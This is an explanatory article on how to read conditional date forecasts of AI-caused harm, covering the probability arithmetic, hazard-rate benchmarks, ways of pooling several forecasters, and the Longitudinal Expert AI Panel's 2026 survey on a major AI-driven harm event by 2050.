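# Forecasting when an AI-caused harm event would happen, if one happens

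## What a conditional date is

Forecasts of harm from artificial intelligence often have two parts. The forecaster first gives the probability that a defined event happens before a cut-off, for instance that an AI system causes a major disaster before the end of 2050. The forecaster then supposes that the event happens and estimates the year. This year is the conditional date. Survey researchers and public forecasting websites collect such dates for events ranging from accidents that kill a few dozen people to human extinction.

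A conditional date is a forecast of when an event would happen if it happens at all. Readers easily mistake it for a prediction that the event will have happened by then. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts put even odds on a major AI-driven harm event by 2035 if one occurs before the end of 2050. The median expert (the one in the middle when the answers are ranked) gave a 62% chance that such an event would happen by 2050. Together, these two forecasts imply a chance of roughly three in ten that one will happen by 2035.

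### Whether and when

The window is the period within which an event must happen to count. The occurrence probability is the forecaster's probability that the event happens within the window. A conditional date may be a single year, but a range of years gives more information. Forecasters usually give the range as quartiles, the three years by which 25%, 50% and 75% of the probability has accumulated. The middle quartile is the median.

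Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, has had a question of this kind open since June 2019. In one copy of Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), the quartiles are July 2029, May 2036 and December 2050. Someone who accepts those figures thinks that, if a catastrophe comes this century, it has a 25% chance of coming before mid-2029 and a 25% chance of coming after 2050. The dates don't show how likely a catastrophe is, so a forecaster who puts its probability at 90% and another who puts it at 0.9% could both accept them.

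An unconditional forecast is the probability that the event has happened by a given year, with the chance that it never happens included. One formula connects it to the two-part answer:

probability by year *t* = occurrence probability × share of the conditional distribution before *t*

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of some AI disaster by the end of 2050, with a conditional median of 2035. Out of a hundred equally likely futures, the disaster happens by the end of 2050 in 40, and in half of those 40 it happens by the end of 2035. The unconditional forecast for the end of 2035 is therefore 20%. If the forecaster's other two conditional quartiles are 2031 and 2041, the unconditional forecast is 10% by the end of 2031 and 30% by the end of 2041.

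| By the end of | Share of the conditional distribution | Unconditional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 25% | 10% |
| 2035 | 50% | 20% |
| 2041 | 75% | 30% |
| 2050 | 100% | 40% |

The right-hand column rises only to 40%, so there is no year in the window by which this forecaster considers the disaster more likely than not to have happened, even though the conditional median is 2035. The same holds whenever the probability of occurrence is below one half.

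Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic for patients whose disease may or may not return. Nicolaie, Taylor and Legrand (2015), in *Vertical modeling*, describe a population in which treatment has cured some people while the rest will eventually have a relapse or another terminal event. They model whether the event can occur separately from when it occurs. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a later review, calls the first the "incidence part" and the second the "latency part". If *p* is the share of patients who are not cured, and *S*(*t*) is the share of those patients still free of the event at time *t*, then the share of all patients still free of it is *p* × *S*(*t*) + (1 − *p*). Subtracting that from 1 gives *p* × (1 − *S*(*t*)), which is the forecasting formula above. The survival curve for the whole population levels off at 1 − *p*, the cured share, just as 60 of the hundred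 futures stay free of disaster.

The parallel has limits. A hospital can estimate both parts from hundreds of patients, but a forecaster has only one future to consider and must estimate both by judgement. Also, a future that counts as disaster-free in a question that runs to 2050 may still include a disaster in 2051, whereas a cured patient stays cured.

The formula also helps with published summaries that drop the condition. In spring 2026 the same panel forecast whether most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and if so, when. The survey defined AGI roughly as an affordable AI system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement and, if it happens, quartiles of 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the date. The heading over this result in the Forecasting Research Institute's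 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". Multiplying the two answers gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because each input is the median of a separate set of answers. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), which happens somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The heading's date is therefore several years too early if read as the year by which AGI is as likely as not.

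### Reasons for splitting the question

A conditional question asks when an event would happen if it does happen, so even forecasters who think the event improbable can give a date. They can't do this with a plain question such as "In what year will AI first cause a disaster of this size?" A forecaster who gives the disaster a 2% chance within the window cannot name a year by which it is 50% likely. They can only answer "never", which leaves out whatever they know about timing. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) instead asks when the last human would die in that case, and the median answer from 66 forecasters was 2046.

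People who plan for disasters also want the two parts separately. Suppose two forecasters both put the chance of an AI disaster by 2035 at 10%. The first gives an occurrence probability of 20% by 2050 and places half of that before 2035. The second gives 80% and places only an eighth of it before 2035. The first forecaster thinks a disaster is unlikely but would come fairly soon if it happened, while the second thinks one is likely but would probably come after 2035. Their shared 10% figure hides this difference. A regulator whose new rules take effect in 2032 can use the conditional distribution to see how much of the danger would come before then, but needs the occurrence probability as well to judge how much money the rules are worth.

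The split also matters for judging remedies. In the model that Nicolaie and colleagues use, a patient's characteristics can affect the chance of cure and the timing of relapse separately, so a treatment that cures people can look different from one that only delays relapse. Safety measures for AI may differ in the same way. A rule that prevents a disaster lowers the occurrence probability, while one that only postpones it makes the conditional date later. Either would lower the forecast for 2035, so that forecast alone would not show which had happened.

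### Two meanings of "conditional"

Forecasters also call a forecast "conditional" when it assumes some event or state of affairs other than the one being forecast. Metaculus' *Introducing conditional pairs* describes a format in which people forecast question A twice, once assuming that question B resolves yes and once assuming that it resolves no. Metaculus later extended the format to dates. *Metaculus introduces conditional continuous questions* gives the example of forecasting the date at which people reach Mars, first assuming that SpaceX reaches orbit and then assuming that it does not. Neither forecast assumes that anyone will reach Mars.

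The 2026 panel used both kinds of condition in one survey. Besides the harm event, it considered a global catastrophe in which AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and at 5% if it is rapid. These figures assume a pace of AI progress but don't assume that the catastrophe happens. They are already occurrence probabilities for each scenario, so multiplying them by an occurrence probability would be a mistake.

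The word "unconditional" is also ambiguous. When the subject is a conditional date, an unconditional forecast is one that does not assume the event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) uses the word for a forecast that assumes nothing about AI capabilities. It presents a dashboard on which AI models forecast the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030. When the models assumed that capabilities would come out at the high end of their own expectations, that probability was 1.42 times their "unconditional" forecast.

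A forecaster may use both kinds of condition together. In *Forecasting the way I think about it*, a professional forecaster explains how to approach a question such as whether there will be an AI-related catastrophe by 2100. The method is to divide the future into a few types of world, then estimate how likely the catastrophe is in each. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance, and thinks a catastrophe has a 50% chance in that case but only a 5% chance otherwise. The occurrence probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. Rapid progress accounts for 10 of those 14 percentage points, so about 70% of the weight in the forecaster's conditional date comes from worlds the forecaster considers unlikely. A person who expects slow AI progress can therefore give an early conditional date.

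### What counts as the event

"Harm event" covers a wide range of events, and thresholds that look similar can count different ones. The panel's threshold was at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. A prediction-market question, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, requires $1 billion in losses and counts each death as $10 million, so 100 deaths are enough. If an aircraft flown by an AI crashed and killed 60 people, it would meet the panel's numerical threshold, but it would meet the market's only if other damage came to at least $400 million. A software failure that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet the market's threshold but not the panel's. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard adds up harm over many incidents, and one of its thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

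Probabilities are much lower for more severe harms. The experts who gave a 62% chance to the panel's harm event by 2050 gave about a 2% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by the same year. Even a catastrophe could fall well short of extinction. In Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), forecasters gave a 45% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would cut the human population by 95% or more.

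A date for "an AI disaster" has no definite meaning without a threshold of harm, and comparing dates across thresholds can mislead even when each is clear. Extinction would also count as an event that kills at least 50 people, so the unconditional probability of extinction by a given year can never exceed that of the smaller harm. Conditional dates don't have to follow the same order. A forecaster can consistently give the smaller harm a 90% chance with a conditional median of 2040, and extinction a 1% chance with a conditional median of 2032. This forecaster thinks extinction would come early if it happened at all, but doesn't expect it to come before the smaller harm.

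A forecasting question needs to specify its time window as well as its threshold. For example, the upper quartile on the Metaculus extinction question is 2101, which would not be a possible answer if the question stopped at 2100.

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether and when a forecast event has occurred. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), they are meant to leave less room for different readings of a question and to make it possible to check forecasters' accuracy later. For a harm event, the hardest part is usually causation. The prediction-market question requires that the harm be a direct consequence of the AI's decisions, actions or output, and that it would not have happened without the AI. It excludes ordinary software bugs and simple single-purpose systems such as speech recognition, and it does not allow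 several smaller incidents to be added together.

Small differences in a question's wording can decide whether an event counts. The 2026 panel also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its most advanced models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released.

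Many surveys ask domain experts and superforecasters the same questions. Superforecasters are generalists whom organisers select for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, which gave it to the best 2% of its volunteers each year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. Superforecasters' track record is mainly on geopolitical questions.

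Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance should occur. Quartiles can be checked in a similar way, since about a quarter of outcomes should fall before the first quartile and half before the median. For conditional dates, this check can count only events that happen within their windows. If a disaster doesn't happen in its window, that is evidence about the forecaster's probability that it would occur, but it doesn't test the date.

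## What probability theory says about reading such a date

A forecaster who thinks an AI disaster is likely will give an early conditional date even if they expect the danger to be the same every year. Under that constant risk, the date depends only on the probability that the disaster occurs and the length of the forecast window. Readers need to calculate this constant-risk date before they can tell whether a forecaster's date reflects a belief that risk will rise or fall.

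### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate for a disaster is 10% a year, then out of a hundred equally likely futures, ten have a disaster in the first year. In the second year the 10% applies to the remaining 90, so nine more have one, and in the third year about eight more do. The yearly count falls because fewer futures remain without a disaster, even though the hazard rate stays at 10%.

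Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a chapter of Princeton course notes, writes the hazard rate at time *t* as

λ(*t*) = *f*(*t*) / *S*(*t*)

Here *S*(*t*) is the probability that the event has not happened by time *t*, and *f*(*t*) is the rate at which the probability that it has happened is rising at time *t*. If λ never changes, then *S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*), where e is about 2.718, and the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. Rodríguez considers this distribution central to the theory but thinks it is probably too simple to use on its own in practice. Its simplicity is useful in a benchmark because it includes no rise or fall in risk.

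The chance of the event in any one year is 1 − e^(−λ), slightly less than the rate λ. For example, a rate of 0.0277 per year gives a 2.73% chance.

### The constant-hazard benchmark

Let the window last *T* years. With a constant hazard rate, the event happens by time *t* with probability 1 − e^(−λ*t*), and at some point in the window with probability 1 − e^(−λ*T*), which is the occurrence probability. Dividing the first by the second gives the benchmark:

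share of the conditional distribution before *t* = (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) / (1 − e^(−λ*T*))

The division discards every future in which the event comes after the window or never comes. Statisticians call this right truncation. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an open textbook, distinguishes it from right censoring, in which the analyst keeps the cases that outlasted the limit and records only that they did. An unconditional forecast resembles censored data because it still counts futures without a disaster by 2050. The benchmark is a truncated exponential distribution, which also appears in work on industrial supply chains such as *An imputation-based approach for parameter estimation in the presence of ambiguous censoring* (2011).

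If the window is the 25 years from the start of 2026 to the end of 2050 and the occurrence probability is 50%, then e^(−25λ) = 0.5, so λ is 0.0277. The conditional median is the time by which the event has a 25% chance of having happened, which is half of the 50%. Solving e^(−λ*t*) = 0.75 gives 10.4 years, which falls in 2036. The same steps give the other rows below.

| Occurrence probability over 25 years | Chance in any one year | First quartile (years in) | Median (years in) | Third quartile (years in) | Median as a calendar year |
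|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 6.1 | 12.3 | 18.6 | 2038 |
| 20% | 0.9% | 5.7 | 11.8 | 18.2 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2.7% | 4.8 | 10.4 | 17.0 | 2036 |
| 75% | 5.4% | 3.7 | 8.5 | 14.9 | 2034 |
| 90% | 8.8% | 2.8 | 6.5 | 12.2 | 2032 |

All five forecasters in the table expect constant risk, yet their medians differ by almost six years. The forecaster at 90% gives an early date because in most futures the disaster happens before the later years arrive. Out of a hundred futures, about nine have it in 2026. Only 11 reach the start of 2050 without it, and one of those has it that year. At 5%, the number of futures without a disaster hardly falls, so each year gets nearly the same share of the disasters and the median is close to the middle of the window.

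If the risk is constant, the median date can never fall after the midpoint of the survey's window. A forecaster who thinks a disaster is very unlikely and has no view about its timing will give a date near the middle of whatever window the survey used.

### Departures from the benchmark

To compare a forecaster's median date with the benchmark, we also need that forecaster's probability that the event occurs. If the median is later than the benchmark for that probability, the forecaster's hazard rate must rise at some point in the window, and if it is earlier, the rate must fall at some point. The 2026 expert panel's median answers were a 62% chance of the event by 2050 and, if the event occurs, even odds that it happens by 2035, which is within about a year of the benchmark.

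The date alone can't support such a conclusion. Suppose the hazard rate starts at zero and grows in proportion to the time elapsed, instead of staying constant. The conditional median then moves from year 10.4 to year 16.1 if the occurrence probability is 50%, and from year 6.5 to year 12.7 if it is 90%. A forecaster who assumes this rising rate and a 90% probability expects the yearly chance of disaster to climb from 0.4% in 2026 to about 17% in 2050, but gives almost the same date as someone who assumes a constant rate and a total risk of 5%.

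An early departure is harder to interpret, because a forecaster's hazard rate can fall without the world becoming any safer. Consider a forecaster who gives a 40% chance that AI systems can't cause a disaster of the specified size. Such futures are like cured patients, for whom *No cure for cure models* sets the time of the event to infinity. In the other 60% of futures, the chance of a disaster is a steady 6.9% a year. The occurrence probability over 25 years is again 50%, but the conditional median is year 7.5 instead of year 10.4. The forecaster's overall chance for the first year is 60% of 6.9%, or 4.1%. After 25 years without a disaster, one is possible in only a fifth of the remaining futures, so the overall chance for the next year is 1.4%, even though the annual chance in those futures is still 6.9%.

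Reliability engineers found the effect in aircraft. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) recounts Frank Proschan's analysis of the times between failures on a number of planes. When he pooled the data, the failure rate seemed to decline, even though machines wear out. The data for each plane were consistent with a constant rate, but the rates differed between planes. A mixture of different constant rates always produces a declining overall rate, because the units most prone to fail tend to fail first.

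The same thing happens when the uncertain hazard rate could be any positive number. *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models* (2026) derives a formula for a pool of mortgages whose constant individual rates follow a gamma distribution, a bell-like or declining curve over positive numbers. The observed rate at time *t* is the initial rate divided by 1 + *ct*, where a larger *c* means that the individual rates are more spread out. A forecaster can also use this formula for uncertainty about a single hazard rate. If the initial estimate is 4% a year with a standard deviation of 4%, *c* is 0.04, and the forecaster's hazard rate falls from 4% to 2% over 25 years. The occurrence probability for those 25 years is 50%, and the conditional median is 8.3 years.

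The mortgage paper also proves that the mixed pool is observationally equivalent to one in which every member has the same declining rate. Likewise, a forecaster who expects safety measures to reduce the risk of an AI disaster can give the same dates and probabilities as one who expects constant risk but doesn't know its level. An interviewer would have to ask for their reasons to tell the two beliefs apart. Agreement with the benchmark is also ambiguous, because a forecaster may expect rising risk and be unsure of its level, and the two effects can cancel.

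Analysts can also create an apparent rise in risk by calculating a hazard rate from the conditional distribution. Rodríguez points out that the hazard rate is always higher among cases that eventually have the event than in the whole population. With a closed window, the gap widens as the end approaches, because every case in the conditional distribution must have the event before the window closes. For the forecaster with constant risk and a 50% occurrence probability, the rate calculated this way starts at 5.5% a year and reaches 8% after ten years and 21% after twenty, while the true rate stays at 2.8%. Multiplying the conditional distribution by the occurrence probability before calculating the rate avoids the error.

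### The later, unconditional median

An unconditional forecast has a median inside the window only if the event has at least a 50% chance of happening in that window. This median is the date by which the cumulative conditional probability reaches 50% divided by the probability that the event happens. That quotient is more than 50% unless the event is certain, so the unconditional median is later than the conditional one.

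| Occurrence probability | Share the conditional distribution must reach | Conditional median (years in) | Unconditional median (years in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | impossible | 10.9 | none in the window |
| 60% | 83% | 9.7 | 18.9 |
| 75% | 67% | 8.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 56% | 6.5 | 7.5 |

These figures assume constant risk. A reader who confuses the medians is off by only a year when the forecaster gives the event a 90% chance of happening, but by more than nine years when the chance is 60%. Reading a conditional date as a plain prediction is therefore most misleading when the forecaster is close to undecided about whether the event will happen.

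Rodríguez draws the same distinction for the median age at marriage, which can refer to the whole population or only to people who eventually marry. The second version is harder to use in practice because nobody can tell whether a person who is still single will eventually marry. Forecasters of a disaster avoid part of this difficulty by using a window that closes at the end of 2050, when everyone will know whether the event happened in time.

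### Dates that recede

When a year passes without the event, a forecaster has to drop that year from the conditional distribution. The remaining years then hold all the probability, so the median moves later. The next table shows this for the forecaster who began at 50% over 25 years and has kept the same constant hazard rate.

| Quiet years so far | Chance of the event in the rest of the window | Conditional median (years from the start) | Years from now to the median |
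|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 43% | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 34% | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 15 | 24% | 19.7 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 13% | 22.4 | 2.4 |

After five years without the event, the date has moved by 3.3 years, from 2036 to 2039, although the forecaster has not changed their mind. Critics who accuse forecasters of moving the goalposts would need stronger evidence than a later conditional date, such as an occurrence probability that stays at 50% when it should have dropped to 43%. Keeping it at 50% with only 20 years left means raising the yearly chance from 2.7% to 3.4%, a change of view that may be reasonable if new evidence supports it.

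The forecaster who allowed a 40% chance that a disaster is impossible learns more from the same five years. Their probability for the rest of the window drops to 39%, because five years without a disaster make it more likely that one is impossible, and their conditional median moves by 4.2 years. Two survey rounds held five years apart should therefore give different dates even if opinions are stable, and only a shift larger than expected is evidence that opinions have changed.

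People find this kind of updating difficult. In *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) gave students a problem about waiting for a late bus. There is a 60% chance that the route is still running. If it is, the bus is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. The correct probability that it comes at all falls to 56% after five minutes without a bus, 43% after fifteen and 20% after twenty-five. The chance that it comes in the next five minutes rises from 10% at the start to 11%, 14% and 20% at those same times.

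A flat conditional distribution implies a rising hazard rate, which is the chance that the event happens in the next interval if it hasn't happened yet. Each interval has the same probability, but the probability that the event is still to come shrinks. A survey respondent who spreads a conditional date evenly over the window because they have no idea about timing therefore implies that the danger grows. If the occurrence probability is 60%, the hazard doubles from 10% in the first sixth of the window to 20% in the last.

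Falk and colleagues tested 61 students on the bus problem and an equivalent one about searching desk drawers for a letter, asking each student about the overall chance and the chance at the next step. Only 12 saw both that the overall chance falls and that the chance at the next step rises, and nobody gave a fully correct set of numbers. Many, including one who insisted that the chance was "80%, and that's it!", kept one of the starting probabilities fixed, as if it were a property of the desk or the bus.

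Students did better when the puzzle gave the unsuccessful outcome a visible place. In a revised version, the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, so a letter that was not in the searchable drawers would be in a locked one. A third of the answers were then correct in one survey, and 56% in another. Students could not apply the method to the bus problem, where none of the 163 answers was correct. The participants were students solving puzzles, not practised forecasters, so the error rates may not apply to expert panels. Still, the experiments give a reason to ask for the occurrence probability again each time a survey asks for the date.

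### The effect of a longer window

Extending the window adds only later years to the conditional distribution, so the median cannot move earlier. With the yearly chance fixed at 2.7%, the median date changes as follows.

| Window, starting in 2026 | Occurrence probability | Conditional median (years in) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, to 2035 | 24% | 4.7 |
| 25 years, to 2050 | 50% | 10.4 |
| 50 years, to 2075 | 75% | 17.0 |
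| 75 years, to 2100 | 88% | 20.8 |
| No end | 100% | 25.0 |

The window matters even more for an improbable event. If the yearly chance is 0.2%, which adds up to 5% over 25 years, extending the window from 2050 to 2100 moves the median from year 12.3 to year 36. An expert who answered two surveys with these windows would give dates more than two decades apart without having changed their mind.

The full conditional distribution for a long window is enough to calculate the median for a shorter one. Suppose a forecaster's quartiles for a window ending in 2100 are 2036, 2050 and 2075. If the window closed at the end of 2050 instead, only the first half of the distribution would remain, and its median would be the original first quartile, 2036. The calculation doesn't work in the other direction, because a survey that stops at 2050 contains no information about what respondents expect afterwards.

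### Combining several forecasters

Surveys usually report the group's median probability that the event will happen and, separately, its median date. Together, the two medians may not describe any consistent forecast, because the people who think a disaster is likely may also be the ones who expect it early.

Suppose three forecasters give an event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening and, if it does happen, a 20%, 50% and 80% chance that it happens before 2035. Their unconditional forecasts for the event happening before 2035 are then 2%, 25% and 72%, which average 33%. If the first and third forecasters swap their conditional forecasts, the unconditional forecasts become 8%, 25% and 18%, which average 17%. The published medians would be 50% for occurrence and 50% for timing in both cases, so readers couldn't tell from them that the average risk is about half as large in the second.

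A better method is to combine the unconditional forecasts first and condition afterwards. The simplest way of combining them is linear pooling, which means taking a weighted average. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, three epidemiologists put the chance that polio will be eradicated by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%, and equal weights give a pooled figure of 50%. If a group averages its members' forecasts of a disaster in this way, its conditional distribution follows:

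group's share before *t* = sum of (each member's occurrence probability × that member's share before *t*) / sum of the occurrence probabilities

The formula weights each member's dates by that member's occurrence probability. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance with a conditional median of 2030, and another gives 10% with a median of 2045. The average of the two medians is 2037 or 2038, but nine tenths of the probability of disaster in the group's pooled forecast comes from the first forecaster. The group median is at the latest the date when the first forecaster's conditional distribution reaches 56%, since 0.9 × 56% is about 50%. If that forecaster puts about 5% on each year around 2030, the group median is about 2031. If the first distribution had reached 75% by the end of 2037 and the second 25%, the group's conditional distribution would be at 70%.

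Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, uses a disease outbreak to show why it matters whether experts' probabilities are averaged before or after assuming that an event occurs. Alice gives a 90% chance of no outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe one. If each first assumes that there is an outbreak, Alice is certain it is mild and Bob is certain it is severe, so an equal average gives 50% to each. Averaging their original beliefs and then assuming an outbreak gives 9% for mild and 91% for severe. Yang defends the second result by arguing that an outbreak would cast doubt on Alice's judgement, since she considered one unlikely. Under linear pooling, the two orders agree when the experts assign the same probability to the assumed event, which in a disaster survey is the disaster occurring.

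Some statisticians think the order shouldn't matter at all. Geometric pooling, which raises each expert's probability to a power and multiplies the results, gives the same answer in either order. Under that rule, the dates of the forecaster at 10% would count as much as those of the forecaster at 90%, and the group median would usually fall between 2030 and 2045. But if any expert gives an outcome zero probability, the group must too. The method therefore fails completely for Alice and Bob, because each possibility has been ruled out by at least one of them. Yang also proves that a rule for which order never matters must always follow a single expert if it respects unanimous preferences and becomes more optimistic about an option whenever all the experts do. Geometric pooling avoids this only by violating one of those two requirements.

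Elkin and Pettigrew conclude that no pooling method suits every purpose. A planner who wants one forecast of both whether and when the event will happen has more reason to weight each panellist's date by the probability that panellist gives the event, because the resulting dates fit the group's average probability for every year. The plain median of the dates is better for someone who wants to know what a typical panellist believes about timing.

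The weighted method has its own weakness, since one member can dominate the result. Suppose one person in a group of ten gives a 90% chance of disaster and the other nine each give 1%. The group's occurrence probability is just under 10%, but the first person supplies 91% of the weight in its conditional distribution. A date published by such a group would mostly reflect one person's opinion, so the organisers ought to report how the weight is distributed.

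### Median, most likely year and mean

The most likely year, or mode, can be far from the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates. Under constant risk, the mode is the first year of the window, whatever the occurrence probability. For the forecaster at 50%, the first year holds 5.5% of the conditional distribution and the last year holds 2.8%. If asked for the single most likely year, this forecaster would answer 2026 in 2026 and 2027 in 2027, without expecting a disaster in either year.

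Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive have a similar skew. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes a distribution from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, the 10th percentile is 2027, and the 90th is some time after 2050. Forethought argues that no single number sums up a distribution like this, and that most people treat a named year as a deadline after which they may complain.

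Newspapers have confused the most likely year with the median. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the Guardian and others compared the group's old most likely year with a newer figure based on medians, which exaggerated how far its forecasts had moved. Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was already 2028 when AI 2027 came out in April 2025, and by January 2026 it was December 2030. The project accepts some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode prominently. The newer figure was also slightly different from a median forecast, because it was the date the project's model produced with every input set to its median. That date can differ considerably from the median of the dates the model produces when the inputs vary.

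*what do you mean by a two year agi timeline* points out that a forecaster who gives any chance that the event never happens has no finite mean (average) date for it. The forecaster can give a mean only on the assumption that the event happens. If the risk is constant and the event has a 50% chance of happening within 25 years, the mean time to the event, given that it happens in that period, is 11.1 years, slightly later than the median of 10.4. If the same risk continued forever, the mean would be 36 years and the median 25.

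## The expert panel that asked for a date directly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, is a group of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer questions about the future of AI roughly once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute began the surveys in June 2025 and, according to Murphy and colleagues, plans to run them for at least three years. In the ninth survey, Wave 9, the Institute asked whether AI will cause a major harm event before the end of 2050 and, if so, when.

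### Who is on the panel

In their paper on the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one: 76 computer scientists, 76 people who work in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public also took part. Over half of the computer scientists and about four fifths of the economists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

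The institute wanted to survey the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, whereas most earlier surveys of AI experts approached people who had published at machine-learning conferences. It compiled lists of highly cited authors, economists who study technology, staff of well-funded AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. It also invited people from *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI, and let invitees recommend colleagues. The lists contained about 4,000 names, and fewer than one in ten took part.

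Because the response rate was so low, the panel could easily differ from the group the institute invited, and it did in some ways. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 14% of invitees. Those figures also include anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or global catastrophes. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents.

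The institute corrects for such gaps by raking, a standard method in opinion polling. It gives more weight to answers from under-represented groups and less to those from over-represented groups, until the weighted panel resembles the people on the original lists. This cut the share with ties to effective altruism to 12% and raised the laboratories' share to 16%. It did not meaningfully change the overall results of the first three surveys, which came before the harm question.

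Raking can't remove a bias within a group. If the economists who accept the invitation are the ones most worried about AI, giving economists more weight doesn't correct for that. This problem is more likely to affect a question about disasters than one about, say, electricity use.

Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters receive half as much, and members of the public receive $8 per survey. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on a survey of five or six questions, or about eight minutes per question. The median superforecaster spent 90 minutes. The institute also awards prizes for accuracy using proper scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe.

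The prizes give panellists much less reason to take care over a forecast of a harm event with a 2050 deadline than over a forecast about next year. Nobody can score the answers until the event happens or the deadline passes, and the survey may have ended long before then. Panellists may still answer honestly and carefully.

LEAP usually asks each panellist for three quartiles when the forecast is a quantity or a date. Panellists also explain their forecasts in writing. The experts' explanations averaged 92 words in the first three waves. People and language models judge the explanations together, and the institute gives prizes for the best ones.

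### The harm event

In Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Assuming such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 and a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. The institute's post on the results doesn't give a date for a 75% chance or any dates for the public.

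Panellists most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

The two thresholds in the question are far apart. At the $10 million per death that one prediction market uses, 50 deaths are equivalent to $500 million, or 0.5% of the financial threshold. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, so a single cyberattack that killed nobody would have to cost almost five times that year's total to count. An attack or a software error that disabled hospitals or a power grid could meet the threshold for deaths with much smaller financial losses. The 62% may therefore mostly reflect accidents and attacks that kill dozens or hundreds of people.

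The institute's post is less clear about how much of the blame must fall on AI. It calls the event "AI-driven" but gives no test for what counts. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a narrower phrase on its dashboard of forecasts by AI models, which asks about global catastrophes in which AI was the "proximate cause". The causes that panellists named suggest a broad reading of "AI-driven", because they include people using AI as a weapon and officers ordering strikes with its help, and in both cases a person makes the decision.

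An air strike that relied on AI to select targets could kill 50 people in minutes. The median expert gave a 38% chance that no qualifying event happens by 2050, which would be surprisingly high if every such strike counted, so many panellists probably used a stricter definition. Those who used a looser one should give both a higher probability and an earlier date. Some of the panel's disagreement may be about what the question means, and the published medians don't show how much.

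Detailed resolution criteria reduce this problem but haven't removed it from LEAP. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school lessons because so many respondents had misunderstood it. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that respondents probably misread another question.

### Does the date carry the 2050 deadline?

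The Forecasting Research Institute introduces the dates with the words "Conditional on a major AI-driven harm event occurring" and doesn't repeat the deadline, but the natural reading is that the event must still occur before the end of 2050. The institute's Wave 8 question about artificial general intelligence has the same design, and its condition clearly refers back to a scenario with a deadline.

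If the condition includes the deadline, the chance of a harm event by 2035 is half of 62%, or 31%. If panellists instead imagined an event at any time in the future, that chance is half the probability that one ever happens. That probability must be between 62% and 100%, so the chance by 2035 would be between 31% and 50%. The figures below assume that the deadline applies, so they are the lowest that the published answers allow.

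| Group | By 2031 | By 2035 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 15.5% | 31% | 62% |
| Superforecasters | 17.5% | 35% | 70% |

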